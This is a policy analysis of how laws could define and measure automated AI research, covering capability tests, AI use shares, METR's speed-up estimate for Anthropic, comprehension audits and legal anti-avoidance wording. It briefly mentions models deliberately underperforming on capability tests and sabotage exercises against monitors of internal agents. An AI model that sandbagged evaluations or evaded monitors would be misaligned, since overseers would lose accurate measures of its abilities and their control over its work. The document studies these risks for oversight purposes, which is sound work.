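The quality of the final results, by contrast, has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, without accelerating. Both trends can be real, because a model can become more efficient by matching the expert's best score sooner, even if it doesn't get much further afterwards. Legislators would have to choose between them, and the choice can change forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the efficiency trend into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, though they described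 the substitution as naive.

TasteVal has three weaknesses as legal evidence. Its 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model is probably better than the experts, but the test can't establish whether it is twice as good. The baseline also depends on who took the test. A larger group of experts would probably have produced a stronger best attempt, which would have lowered the model's score. Finally, Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that developers can't train on them, so a company facing a penalty based on the test couldn't examine them. A court could let an independent expert inspect the tasks under seal, but somebody would have to write new ones if they leaked.

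The tasks have quick feedback and easily verified answers, so the result may overstate how well models handle slow or ambiguous research. A model might also deliberately underperform on any capability test, and its score would then understate its ability.

Outside testers need access to the model before its release, and so far companies have set the terms of that access. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks. Anthropic could review and edit the published summary. METR stated that it had not designed the work to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, but an evaluator acting under a statute would need to verify compliance.

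### How much of the research AI does

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, several of which describe how a company uses AI in its research. A company could report how many researchers it employs, how they spend their time, how it divides its computing power, what role AI plays in major decisions, and which actions its agents may take without approval. It could also report the capital share of its research, meaning the percentage of research spending that goes to computing power.

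Capital share is easy to calculate, and accountants could audit it, but a regulator could not tell from it alone whether a laboratory had automated work or bought more compute. Suppose a laboratory spends $3 billion a year on compute and $1 billion on staff, for a capital share of 75 percent. If agents replace half the staff, the share rises to 3 / 3.5, or 86 percent. If the laboratory instead keeps all its staff and doubles its compute, the share rises to 6 / 7, which is also 86 percent.

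A breakdown of compute use would help distinguish the two cases, because automation should increase the share used to run models inside the company. Chan and colleagues note that somebody still has to build a system to classify what the chips are doing. A list of the actions that agents may take alone is easier to obtain, but it records only permissions. A company might allow its agents to start training runs even if they never do so.

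Epoch AI's automation scale describes the work itself, so it is the best way to measure use. Bodkin and colleagues report that Anthropic applied the scale to its own research in August 2026 and found that Claude led 26 percent of the work and at least collaborated on more than 90 percent. They point out that a person has to approve the work that AI leads but doesn't have to understand it.

The figure of 26 percent depends on what counts as the total. Suppose a team does 100 hours of research a week, and AI leads 26 of them. If the team then has agents run another 100 hours' worth of minor experiments that it wouldn't have run before, AI leads 126 of 200 hours, or 63 percent, although the original work hasn't changed. A law would need to specify whether to weight tasks by the hours they would take a person, by their cost or by their importance to the next model.

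Anthropic also graded itself. An inspector with access to the company's logs could draw 100 tasks at random and grade them again. If the true share were 26 percent, the inspector would usually find a share between 17 and 35 percent. That is precise enough to catch a company that reported 26 percent when the true share was 60 percent, but not to enforce a threshold of 30 percent.

Even an accurate measure of how much AI is used in research is weak evidence of danger, because the AI may not be doing the steps that limit how fast research moves. As legal evidence, it is better suited to a duty to report than to a ban. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up reporting for several of these metrics, including compute use and capital share, and keep it confidential because companies consider the details commercially sensitive.

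### How much faster progress becomes

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the most thorough attempt to measure speed, METR's assessment of Anthropic. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

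METR relied mainly on an index that combines many capability tests into one score. It found that Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

Including other developers' models in the analysis lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. The index also covers only well-specified tasks, and many of its tests are close to saturation.

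These ranges would cause trouble in court if a legal duty began when the pace of progress doubled. A company could cite the 1.4 and a regulator the 2.8, both from the same careful study. The estimate is good evidence that progress at Anthropic has accelerated, but it can't establish whether the pace has doubled.

Readers also can't check METR's assessment. METR listed the evidence it had seen but could not describe, which included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. It added that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split its compute between capabilities and safety. A court that received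 this assessment as evidence would have to trust METR's judgment without seeing most of the basis for it.

METR was also able to compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version put the speed-up below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic called it plausible that its overall speed-up exceeded two, although it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". A regulator should therefore require the estimate and its range, not just a yes or no.

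A faster pace also does not necessarily mean danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, even though it thought the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold.

In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and more investment in the organization.

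The two findings concern different companies and different indexes, so both could be correct. METR's finding deserves more weight because METR is independent of the company it assessed, whereas Google DeepMind assessed itself. Google DeepMind's position is also unclear. The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) that, in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. His statement might still fit a steady trend, because if research keeps getting harder, AI could be doing a great deal just to keep progress from slowing.

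### Why the cause is hard to isolate

To measure how much AI contributes to a company's progress, an evaluator would need to know how fast the company would have moved without AI, which can't be observed directly. The company could take agents away from half its teams for six months, but it would fall behind competitors. The teams also share code, data and results, so those without agents would still benefit from AI.

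Other causes of faster progress usually coincide with AI automation. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026), Todd suggested that Claude Mythos's jump in performance might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute, which Anthropic could not keep repeating. With five more months of data, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the overall acceleration, but thought that other factors unrelated to AI had probably contributed in late 2025.

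METR's best guess is that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, and it considers this figure substantially uncertain. Taken literally, the guess changes the headline result. With the old pace set at 1, the increase to 1.9 is 0.9, and AI would account for 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of it. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.9 − 0.72 = 1.18. AI would therefore have made progress this many times as fast as it would otherwise have been:

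1.9 / 1.18 ≈ 1.6

If a law's trigger referred to acceleration "caused by AI", the relevant figure would be 1.6, not 1.9, and would depend on a guess.

Asking researchers how much AI helps them is much cheaper. But METR (2026) concluded in May that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's own research had also found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes Anthropic for omitting basic information about a later survey, such as the question it asked and how long people spent answering it. Surveys would be even less reliable if employees knew that their answers could impose a legal duty on their employer.

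### Whether the gains feed on themselves

A doubled pace could be a one-time gain or the start of a loop in which each improvement produces a larger one. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes a ratio that separates the two:

*R* = (*χ* × *a*) / *σ*

Here *a* is how much a gain in AI capability would raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way. *χ* is the fraction of that benefit that reaches the next model after review, testing and training, and *σ* is the rate at which research gets harder as capability advances. Improvements amplify from one development cycle to the next when *R* is above 1 and fade when it is below 1.

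For example, suppose one step up in capability makes research 10 percent more productive, 60 percent of the benefit reaches the next model, and the same step makes further progress 5 percent harder. Then *R* = (0.6 × 10) / 5 = 1.2. If human review became a bottleneck and only 40 percent of the benefit reached the next model, *R* would fall to 0.8.

When research is fast compared with the time it takes to build a new model, an extra gain grows by about 20% per cycle, so it takes almost four cycles to double. That is nearly two years with six-month cycles and less than eight months with two-month cycles.

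Fast progress therefore doesn't prove that the loop feeds itself. In Burtsev's basic model, buying more chips speeds up research without changing *R*. It is more worrying for lawmakers that a company could pass *R* = 1 while its progress still looked ordinary, because the amplification starts slowly. A trigger based on speed would not respond until later.

Measuring each company separately could also miss the loop, because companies copy one another's published methods, hire one another's staff and use the same tools. Suppose each of two laboratories has an *R* of 0.8 from its own work, and improvements at the other laboratory add 0.3. Together they have a ratio of 1.1, although neither would exceed 1 alone.

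Most of the inputs to *R* are not yet observable. An inspector could estimate the length of a development cycle from company records. However, Burtsev notes that existing tests do not identify *a*, which is how much a gain in AI research ability raises the productivity of later AI development. Estimating *χ* would require a company to trace individual improvements through to its next model. Estimating *σ* is harder because researchers would need to see how fast progress slows while AI's contribution stays constant, and that contribution keeps growing. Nobody could currently enforce a law that used *R* as a trigger. The ratio is more useful as a guide to what evaluators should try to measure over several generations of models.

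### How much people still understand

The usual evidence of oversight is that a person reviewed the work. Bodkin and colleagues examined how reliable that evidence is in open-source AI projects, where reviews are public. They studied 54,000 to 162,000 accepted code submissions per quarter, most of them from late 2025 to mid-2026, and compared them with those from early 2024, before coding agents were common.

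People still formally reviewed about 80 percent of ordinary contributors' submissions that showed no sign of AI, the same as before, so a legal test that counted reviews would have shown almost no change for these contributors. But the number of review comments per thousand lines fell to 46 percent of its early 2024 level for submissions with no sign of AI, and to 36 percent for those that used it. The typical regular contributor was submitting almost three times as much code, so reviewers may have been making about as many comments as before, spread over more lines.

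These projects differ from the private work of frontier companies, and a short review can still be a good one. Bodkin and colleagues therefore propose testing understanding directly, through what they call comprehension audits. The process has six steps:

1. Outside auditors with expertise comparable to the staff's spend time in the company learning its systems and methods.
2. They follow code changes, experiments and upcoming releases, and look for signs of declining attention, such as fewer review comments.
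3. They choose pieces of work to audit, some at random and some because of those signs. One piece might be a change to the training recipe that took hundreds of agent runs.
4. They study the records, then call in the people responsible at short notice for an oral examination of up to about 90 minutes, and grade the result as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure.
5. After a failure, the company pauses the release of anything that depends on the work, including releases for internal use, until its staff can show that they understand it. The staff can appeal.
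6. The auditors report trends to the company's leaders and to a review board, and publish a redacted version.

Suppose agents ran 300 experiments and recommended removing a certain type of text from a model's training data, and the team agreed. An auditor could ask why the team chose that filter, what else it removed and how it might fail. Staff could use AI to find and display files, but they would have to answer the questions themselves. At least one person would need to thoroughly understand each important part of the design, code and process. Nobody would have to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, because researchers in general can't yet do that.

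Auditors would assess what people understood when they approved the work, so studying just before the audit should not help. The proposal also forbids companies from disciplining staff who fail, since fear of losing their jobs would give people a strong reason to hide what they didn't know.

The audits would examine only a sample. If nobody understood a quarter of the company's work, 17 random audits would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure:

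1 − 0.75^17 ≈ 0.99

If the share were 5 percent, the auditors would need 90 audits for the same chance. The results of a small sample are also hard to interpret. A company could pass 17 audits in a row even if nobody there understood about 16 percent of the work. One failure among 17 would justify a closer look but would be poor grounds for a heavy fine.

No company has tried these audits, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that their grading criteria are immature. Two auditors might grade the same answer differently. Few people have the expertise to conduct an audit, and many of them work for the companies or depend on them for access. But an audit has an advantage over a statistic as legal evidence, because a judge could read the transcript and see what an engineer was unable to explain.

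A deeper objection is that AI may soon review AI's work better than people can, and some researchers already want to automate the whole process without human inspection. Bodkin and colleagues answer that nobody has shown AI review to be adequate, and people should stay involved until somebody does. This rule is reasonable for now, but it would become a burden if human understanding turned out to add little safety.

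Regulators could also measure whether a company's safeguards work when nobody understands every detail. Chan and colleagues suggest instructing an AI system to sabotage research in a controlled copy of the company's systems and counting how often the monitors catch it. Bot Mutiny notes that in a related exercise, METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found vulnerabilities. Such tests measure whether someone would notice deliberate sabotage, but not whether people understand the ordinary work that gets through.

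### Comparing the four

Speed is closest to what worries lawmakers, but it takes the most work to measure and gives the least warning. Capability tests can give the most warning, because a model can usually do a job before a company hands the job over. Chan and colleagues recommend reading several metrics together. Rising use of AI in major decisions, for example, would be more alarming if the number of defects in its work were also rising. The scores below assume that the law gives an outside evaluator access to models, records and staff.

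| What the law measures | Best instrument | Outside checkability | Cost | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | TasteVal | Good: an evaluator can repeat the test, though the tasks are secret | Medium: up to 1,920 chip-hours per model, plus new tasks as old ones leak or saturate | Long: ability usually comes before use |
| Use | Epoch AI's scale, checked against logs and compute records | Fair: an inspector can regrade a sample, but the total is open to dispute | Low: companies already hold most of the records | Medium: use can rise before progress does |
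| Speed | An assessment like METR's of Anthropic | Poor: the evidence is confidential and the cause uncertain | High: about 27 person-weeks for one company | Short: the evidence comes from models that already exist |
| Oversight | Comprehension audits | Fair: transcripts allow review, but nobody has tested the grading | High: expert auditors inside each company | Medium: understanding can decline before anything goes wrong |

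## How could a developer stay outside a definition, and what wording prevents it?

Nvidia had to design slower chips to stay outside the export limits. A company that wanted to avoid a law on automated research might not have to change its research. It could give the work to another company, move it abroad, keep the model in-house, have someone click "approve" on everything or stop keeping the relevant figures. Lawmakers in other fields have faced similar tactics, so there is evidence of how well their wording works. Most of it prevents more avoidance but leaves honest companies less sure whether the law covers them.

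### Splitting the company

A laboratory could train its models in one subsidiary and run its research agents in another. New York's RAISE Act would cover the subsidiary that trains the models. The other only uses a model that someone else developed, and such companies are not frontier developers, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a guide by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

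The usual remedy is to count affiliates, meaning companies under common control, as one company. California's SB 53 does this for revenue. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) covers control "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries", so adding holding companies doesn't change which companies count as affiliates. But the law doesn't combine affiliates' computing. If one subsidiary pretrains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and a sister company adds 6 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the model exceeds 10^26, yet each company could argue that it did not use that much itself. The state could reply that the total includes the original training run. Lawmakers could settle this by combining affiliates' computing, as they do revenue.

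The U.S. House version of the FRONTIER Act has a worse flaw because, read literally, it treats companies as affiliates only when one controls the other, or a third controls both, "through an intermediary". Suppose a laboratory has spent $12 billion on AI in three years and directly owns a sales company that earned $6 billion. The sales company's revenue wouldn't count because there is no intermediary, and the laboratory might not need an independent assessor. A court would probably reject that reading, but California's wording avoids the dispute.

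A rule that counts affiliates can also wrongly treat small companies as large ones. Under US small-business lending rules, a start-up controlled by an investor may have to count the employees of the investor's other companies as its own. In 2020 this threatened to exclude small start-ups from pandemic relief loans.

It also misses independent contractors, whom the laboratory does not control. In California, moving work to contractors could also leave the people doing it without SB 53's whistleblower protections, because legislators removed contractors from those protections, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The FRONTIER Act has broader wording for emergency orders, which let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a dangerous model. An order would bind the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knows of it and "acts in concert"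 with them. A law could similarly treat research done on a developer's behalf as the developer's own, but it would then need an exception for minor suppliers, such as data-labeling firms.

Tax law has a more general tool for arrangements that nobody foresaw. In 1928 Evelyn Gregory wanted to sell shares her company owned without paying tax on a dividend. She created a second company, moved the shares into it and dissolved it six days after creating it. Every step followed the tax code's rules for reorganizing a business. The Supreme Court ruled against her in 1935 because the second company had no business purpose.

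Congress put a version of this principle into the tax code in 2010. Where it applies, a transaction counts only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position apart from tax and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose other than saving tax. The penalty is 20 percent of the underpaid tax, or 40 percent if the taxpayer did not disclose the relevant facts. An AI law could likewise let a regulator disregard a new contractor if the same people were still using the same model and chips and the laboratory had no substantial reason for the change other than avoiding the law.

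Both honest and evasive companies find this rule hard to plan around. Congress left courts to decide when the 2010 test applies, so a taxpayer can't always tell in advance whether it will apply. Britain tries to limit this uncertainty in its general anti-abuse rule by covering only arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as reasonable. The tax authority must also get an opinion from an independent panel before using the rule.

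### Moving abroad

New York's law covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes. A company that sells a chatbot would have to give up its New York customers to avoid the law, but the owner of a model used only for research could run it in Texas without losing any customers. Even then, a single employee operating the model from Manhattan might bring it under the law.

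A developer might be able to avoid the FRONTIER Act by moving a project out of the country. The Act applies to companies operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", but American courts presume that a statute does not apply abroad unless Congress clearly says so, and they have held that a general reference to foreign commerce isn't enough. A foreign subsidiary that trained and used its models entirely overseas would therefore have a reasonable argument that the Act did not cover it.

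Export law covers activity abroad through catch-all controls, which depend on what an exporter knows about the end use or the buyer, whatever the item's technical parameters. An AI law could similarly forbid an American company to supply chips, model weights or staff to a foreign project that the company knows will automate frontier research without the safeguards required at home. This duty would still bind the company if it moved its data center abroad.

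A seller can try to avoid a rule that depends on what they know by not asking questions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed Decision Tool Glossary* therefore treats "reason to know" as a variant of "know", and under the export regulations, knowledge is inferred when someone deliberately avoids the facts. Officials have enforced rules that depend on the buyer, as in the 1998 case against an IBM subsidiary.

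A catch-all requires sellers to investigate their customers and guess how much investigation is enough. A cautious company may refuse lawful business instead. A catch-all also does little about a foreign project that needs nothing more from the United States.

### Keeping the model in-house

Under both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, a company "deploys" a model only when it makes the model available to a third party. Deployment triggers the duty to publish a report on the model's intended uses and risks, so a company that never released its best research model would never have to publish a report on it.

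Both texts have separate duties for internal use, but California's are loose. A company must regularly send the state a summary of "any assessment" of risk from internal use, so a company that made no assessment has nothing to summarize. The state keeps these summaries confidential. A company's safety framework must also describe how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively" in-house, but the law doesn't define "extensively."

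The simplest remedy is to list more verbs. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to register before they "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model, and would fine them $10,000 a day for failing to register. Such broad wording is reasonable for registration, which is a light duty. But heavier duties attached to the same verbs would also apply to a laboratory that used its model only to answer employees' questions about health insurance.

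The Chemical Weapons Convention handles a similar problem by defining weapons according to their intended purpose. Chlorine purifies drinking water and can also kill people, so a ban on poisonous chemicals would have covered much of industry. In the text published by the OPCW, the treaty's implementing body, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes include industry, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement.

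The second condition matters because intent is easy to misstate. *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention, the government body that implements the treaty, explains that the objective test guards against abuse of the intent test. A factory that claims to make pesticide but holds a hundred times as much of an ingredient as its production needs has to explain why.

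The purpose criterion has remained useful. When attackers used the nerve agent Novichok in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, it was not on the treaty's lists of chemicals, but it still counted as a chemical weapon because they used it as a poison. The lists exist because inspectors need something more definite to check than purpose. Member states added Novichok to them the next year.

The same breadth caused trouble when the United States copied the criterion into its criminal law. Carol Anne Bond put irritating chemicals on the door, car and mailbox of her husband's lover, who burned her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that Congress had not meant the statute to cover such a crime. The treaty's exception for law enforcement, by contrast, was worded so loosely that it could exempt too much. Russian forces pumped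 an anesthetic gas into a Moscow theater in 2002 to end a siege, killing more than a hundred hostages. Member states took until 2021 to decide that law enforcement did not include spraying such drugs.

A law on AI research could cover all in-house use of a frontier model except for listed purposes, such as customer support or safety testing, as long as the amount of computing fits the purpose. If a laboratory declared safety tests that need 500 chips and its records showed 40,000 chips running the model, an inspector wouldn't have to prove intent. The list would have to be narrower than the treaty's, because an exception for "research" would exempt the AI research that lawmakers wanted to cover.

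### Altering the model

A company could also change a model just enough to fall outside a definition while the model still does the same work. Drug makers did this in the 1980s by altering a molecule slightly each time the government banned one. Congress responded with the Federal Analogue Act of 1986, which treats a substance intended for human consumption as a banned drug if it meets two conditions. Its chemical structure must be "substantially similar" to that of a seriously restricted drug, and it must have a similar or stronger effect, or the seller must claim or intend that it does.

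Chemists have no agreed way to measure how similar two substances are. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers' Supreme Court brief in *McFadden v. United States* (2015) argued that federal appeals courts used markedly different tests because scientists had reached no consensus. In 1992 a federal judge in Colorado dismissed charges over one substance after experts disagreed about whether it was an analogue. The judge found the Act too vague as applied to that substance.

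The brief supported Stephen McFadden, who had sold "bath salts", a stimulant drug. In June 2015 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that prosecutors had to prove more about what he knew, and it sent the case back (SCOTUSblog, *McFadden v. United States*, 2015). Prosecutors could show either that the seller knew the law controlled the substance or that he knew the features that made it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the Act (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *SCOTUS clarifies the knowledge requirement applicable to prosecutions*, 2015).

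The ruling protects people who make an honest mistake, and the Court noted that a knowledge requirement eases concerns about vagueness. But JURIST's *Supreme Court rules prosecutors must prove dealers knew synthetic drugs were illegal* (2015) pointed out that the ruling could make convictions for unlisted drugs harder to get. For fentanyl, the government eventually stopped relying on similarity. In 2018 it temporarily banned every substance made by changing fentanyl's structure in specified ways, and Congress made the ban permanent in 2025.

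A ban on AI models "substantially similar" to a prohibited one would be at least as uncertain, because two models can have the same design and very different abilities, or the reverse. Unless it provided otherwise, an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would instead cover any model made by modifying the named model's weights, including by merging, and any later model trained "in substantial part" on its outputs, which would include distillation. It is easier to establish from training records where a model came from than to get experts to agree on what it resembles. The rule is still too broad in places, because it would cover a harmless spam filter that the company trained on the named model's outputs. It would also miss a model just as dangerous as the named one if the company trained it from scratch.

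### Keeping no records

A developer that expected requests under the U.S. House draft of the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act could stop keeping the metrics it would have to disclose. Officials could still ask for an estimate of unreviewed AI work, but there would be fewer records for the developer to base it on or for officials to check it against.

Export law offers a way to make a company bear the consequences of missing records. Many controls apply to items "specially designed" for a controlled product, such as a part for a military aircraft. For decades the phrase had no general definition. Some companies treated any slightly modified part as specially designed, while others exempted a modified part if it performed like an uncontrolled one. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2013) wrote a definition, two commenters cited the minutes of a 1975 CoCom meeting to support their preferred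 reading.

The bureau wanted a test under which ten people with the same facts would reach the same answer. It found it easier to describe what the phrase should exclude than what it should include, so it wrote the definition in two steps. For parts and software, the first step covers anything "for use in or with" a controlled item, however insignificant. The second releases anything that meets one of several exclusions, such as an ordinary screw or a part equivalent to one already used in an uncontrolled product. A part is also excluded if documents from the time it was developed show that the company developed it for general use.

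The bureau admitted that this was stricter than many companies had understood the old rule to be, and accepted that the first step would sometimes cover more than it should. ION Geophysical, which makes equipment for oil exploration, had objected that the proposed version would tighten controls across the industry. Others worried about decades-old parts whose design records no longer existed. The bureau replied that most of these parts would already have appeared in an ordinary product and so would qualify for release.

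The definition has worked better than the undefined phrase but has not passed the ten-person test. Nearly a decade later, Peter Jeydel, an export lawyer at Steptoe, wrote that the rule had caused much confusion at first and still had gray areas. It is often unclear, for instance, whether a feature affects a part's performance or only its shape. Jeydel advised asking the bureau for an official classification, and in his experience it often accepted a well-argued proposal. Companies can therefore get certainty by applying separately for each product.

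For AI research software, the first step would catch almost every programming tool, but the rule about documents is useful. A law could count all AI research as unreviewed unless logs made at the time showed that a person had reviewed it. A company that stopped keeping logs would then have to report the worst possible figure. The rule would also punish an honest company that lost its logs in a computer failure, so it should allow other reliable evidence in that case.

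### What would count as human review

Those logs would be of little use if they recorded only clicks, which could happen because the monitoring bill does not define "human review". SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act refer to cyberattacks and other crimes that a model commits with no "meaningful human oversight", but neither defines that phrase.

European data protection law has already dealt with token approval. It restricts important decisions about people that are "based solely on automated processing", and companies could have avoided the restriction by having an employee approve whatever the computer decided. In response, regulators wrote in guidelines that the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court applied this idea in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. It found that the human involvement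 Uber described was little more than symbolic.

Authority and competence are not enough when one person has to approve hundreds of items a day. A definition for AI research would need at least four parts:

- **Time:** reviewers have as many working hours as qualified people need to check the work properly, based on a timed trial.
- **Competence:** the reviewer can explain what the change does and how it could fail, without relying only on the agent's description. Comprehension audits could test this.
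- **Power to refuse:** the change can't take effect before approval, the reviewer can reject it without a manager's consent, and nobody's pay or targets depend on the number of approvals.
- **Sampling:** a company that checks only some of the work chooses it at random after the agents have submitted it, and counts only those items as reviewed.

Consider a laboratory whose agents submit 6,000 code changes a day. It has 40 reviewers, who each spend six hours a day reviewing and between them approve every change. By its own count, none of the work goes without human review. But the reviewers have 40 × 360 = 14,400 minutes a day, which leaves this much for each change:

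14,400 / 6,000 = 2.4 minutes

Now suppose an outside evaluator picks 50 typical changes and finds that the laboratory's senior engineers need an average of 20 minutes to check one. In their 14,400 minutes a day, the 40 reviewers can properly review 14,400 / 20 = 720 changes, or 12 percent of the total. The laboratory would have to report that at least 88 percent of its changes went without human review, even though a person had approved every one.

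The laboratory can still use those 720 reviews well. Suppose 500 of the daily changes affect training data, safety tests or what the agents may do without permission. Reviewing all of these takes 10,000 minutes. The remaining 4,400 minutes are enough to check 220 of the other 5,500 changes, or 4 percent. If 1 percent of those changes have a serious fault, the chance that a day's sample includes at least one is:

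1 − 0.99^220 ≈ 0.89

The sample will therefore probably alert the laboratory to a widespread problem within a day or two, if reviewers recognize the faults they see. But it won't stop most of the faulty changes, because each has only a 4 percent chance of being selected. For that reason, the 5,280 changes outside the sample shouldn't count as reviewed.

An inspector can check whether reviewers use their power to refuse changes by looking at how many they reject. If 40 reviewers approved 120,000 changes in a month and rejected none, the agents' work might have been excellent, or the reviewers might have stopped reading it. To find out, the inspector could submit 50 changes with known faults without telling the reviewers, using a copy of the system where the changes could do no harm. If the reviewers approved 45 of them, their power to refuse would be a very weak safeguard.

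The laboratory could try to get around the time requirement by combining every ten changes into one. It would then report 600 changes a day, which would take only 12,000 minutes to review at 20 minutes each. All the work would appear to be reviewed, though nobody had read any more code. The evaluator should therefore repeat the timed trial whenever the typical size of a change grows.

Even a careful definition would misjudge some companies. A laboratory with excellent automatic tests and few reviewers would look worse than one with poor tests and many reviewers. Good software can also help people review faster, so the trial should let engineers use their normal tools, as long as they still catch the planted faults. These errors matter less in a reporting duty than in a ban. A ban on unreviewed changes would require this laboratory to hire nearly 300 more reviewers or cut its agents' output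 by 88 percent, while a reporting duty would only require it to report 88 instead of zero.

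## Who should be able to change the definition, and how fast?

A law that sets thresholds in operations, dollars or minutes of review will need new numbers within a few years. Legislators can change the numbers themselves, let an agency do it, write a formula that adjusts them automatically, or set an expiry date that forces a new decision. They can also let officials name the systems that worry them instead of using thresholds. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department named two of Anthropic's models, and within hours nobody could use them.

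### Changing the statute

SB 53 leaves every change to the California legislature. The state's Department of Technology recommends updates each year, starting by January 1, 2027, but its advice has no legal effect. SB 53 itself went from introduction to signature between January and September 2025. At that pace, a bill adopting the first recommendation would normally take effect on January 1, 2028. If algorithmic efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, a model that needed 10^26 operations at the time of the recommendation would by then need 1.7 × 10^25.

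Legislators considered faster ways to change the definition. Amendments to SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let a state body update the definition of a covered model starting in 2027, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. An early draft of SB 53 gave the attorney general a similar power, but the final version replaced it with recommendations to the legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Elected legislators therefore still decide who faces fines of up to $1 million.

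SB 53 also limits what the department is likely to recommend. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test for coverage is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Each aim is sensible, but together they favor thresholds based on compute and revenue over capability tests, which a developer can run only once a model exists.

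### Letting an agency change the number

The 1998 defense act let the president change the MTOPS level for computer exports, but only after reporting to four congressional committees and then waiting 180 days. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in October 2000, as the amended text in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604* shows. The limits were doubling about every eight months at the time, so the computers that officials were tracking could become 1.7 times as fast during a 180-day wait.

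Congress made some parts of the act harder to change than others. The president had to wait 120 days to remove a country from tier 3, and could not remove China, Russia, India or Pakistan at all. An AI law could similarly let an agency revise a compute figure but allow only the legislature to change which activities the law covers.

The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations through a delegated act, a regulation it writes under a power in the original law. Under *Article 51* of the Act, it must amend the threshold when technological developments make this necessary, so it can move the number in either direction. It first consults experts from the member states. Under *Article 97*, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three.

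The three-month objection period is short by legislative standards, but the Commission has been slow to use its power to change the threshold. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that the Commission still had not committed to a change in April 2026, although observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months. Officials had not decided what they wanted, so the objection period had not begun.

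### A power that only goes up

The FRONTIER Act would let officials increase its thresholds for compute, revenue and AI spending, but not reduce them. Officials would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and publish their reasons. Any increase would take effect at least 180 days after they issued the final regulation.

The bill by the U.S. House of Representatives also tells officials to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest. They must take advances in algorithmic efficiency into account. Officials could not follow both instructions if efficiency gains called for a lower number. At sixfold a year, what took 10^26 operations when the bill passed would take this many at the first two-year review:

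10^26 / 6^2 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24

Officials might conclude that the threshold should be lower, but they could only leave it at 10^26 or raise it. Congress would have to pass a new law to lower it, and arguably even to reverse an increase that turned out to be a mistake.

Drafters have reason to let an agency raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Smaller developers tend to use less compute, so a lower threshold could bring them under the law, and investors may hesitate to fund a startup that an agency could regulate at any time. A one-way power also prevents a hostile administration from lowering the threshold to reach companies it dislikes.

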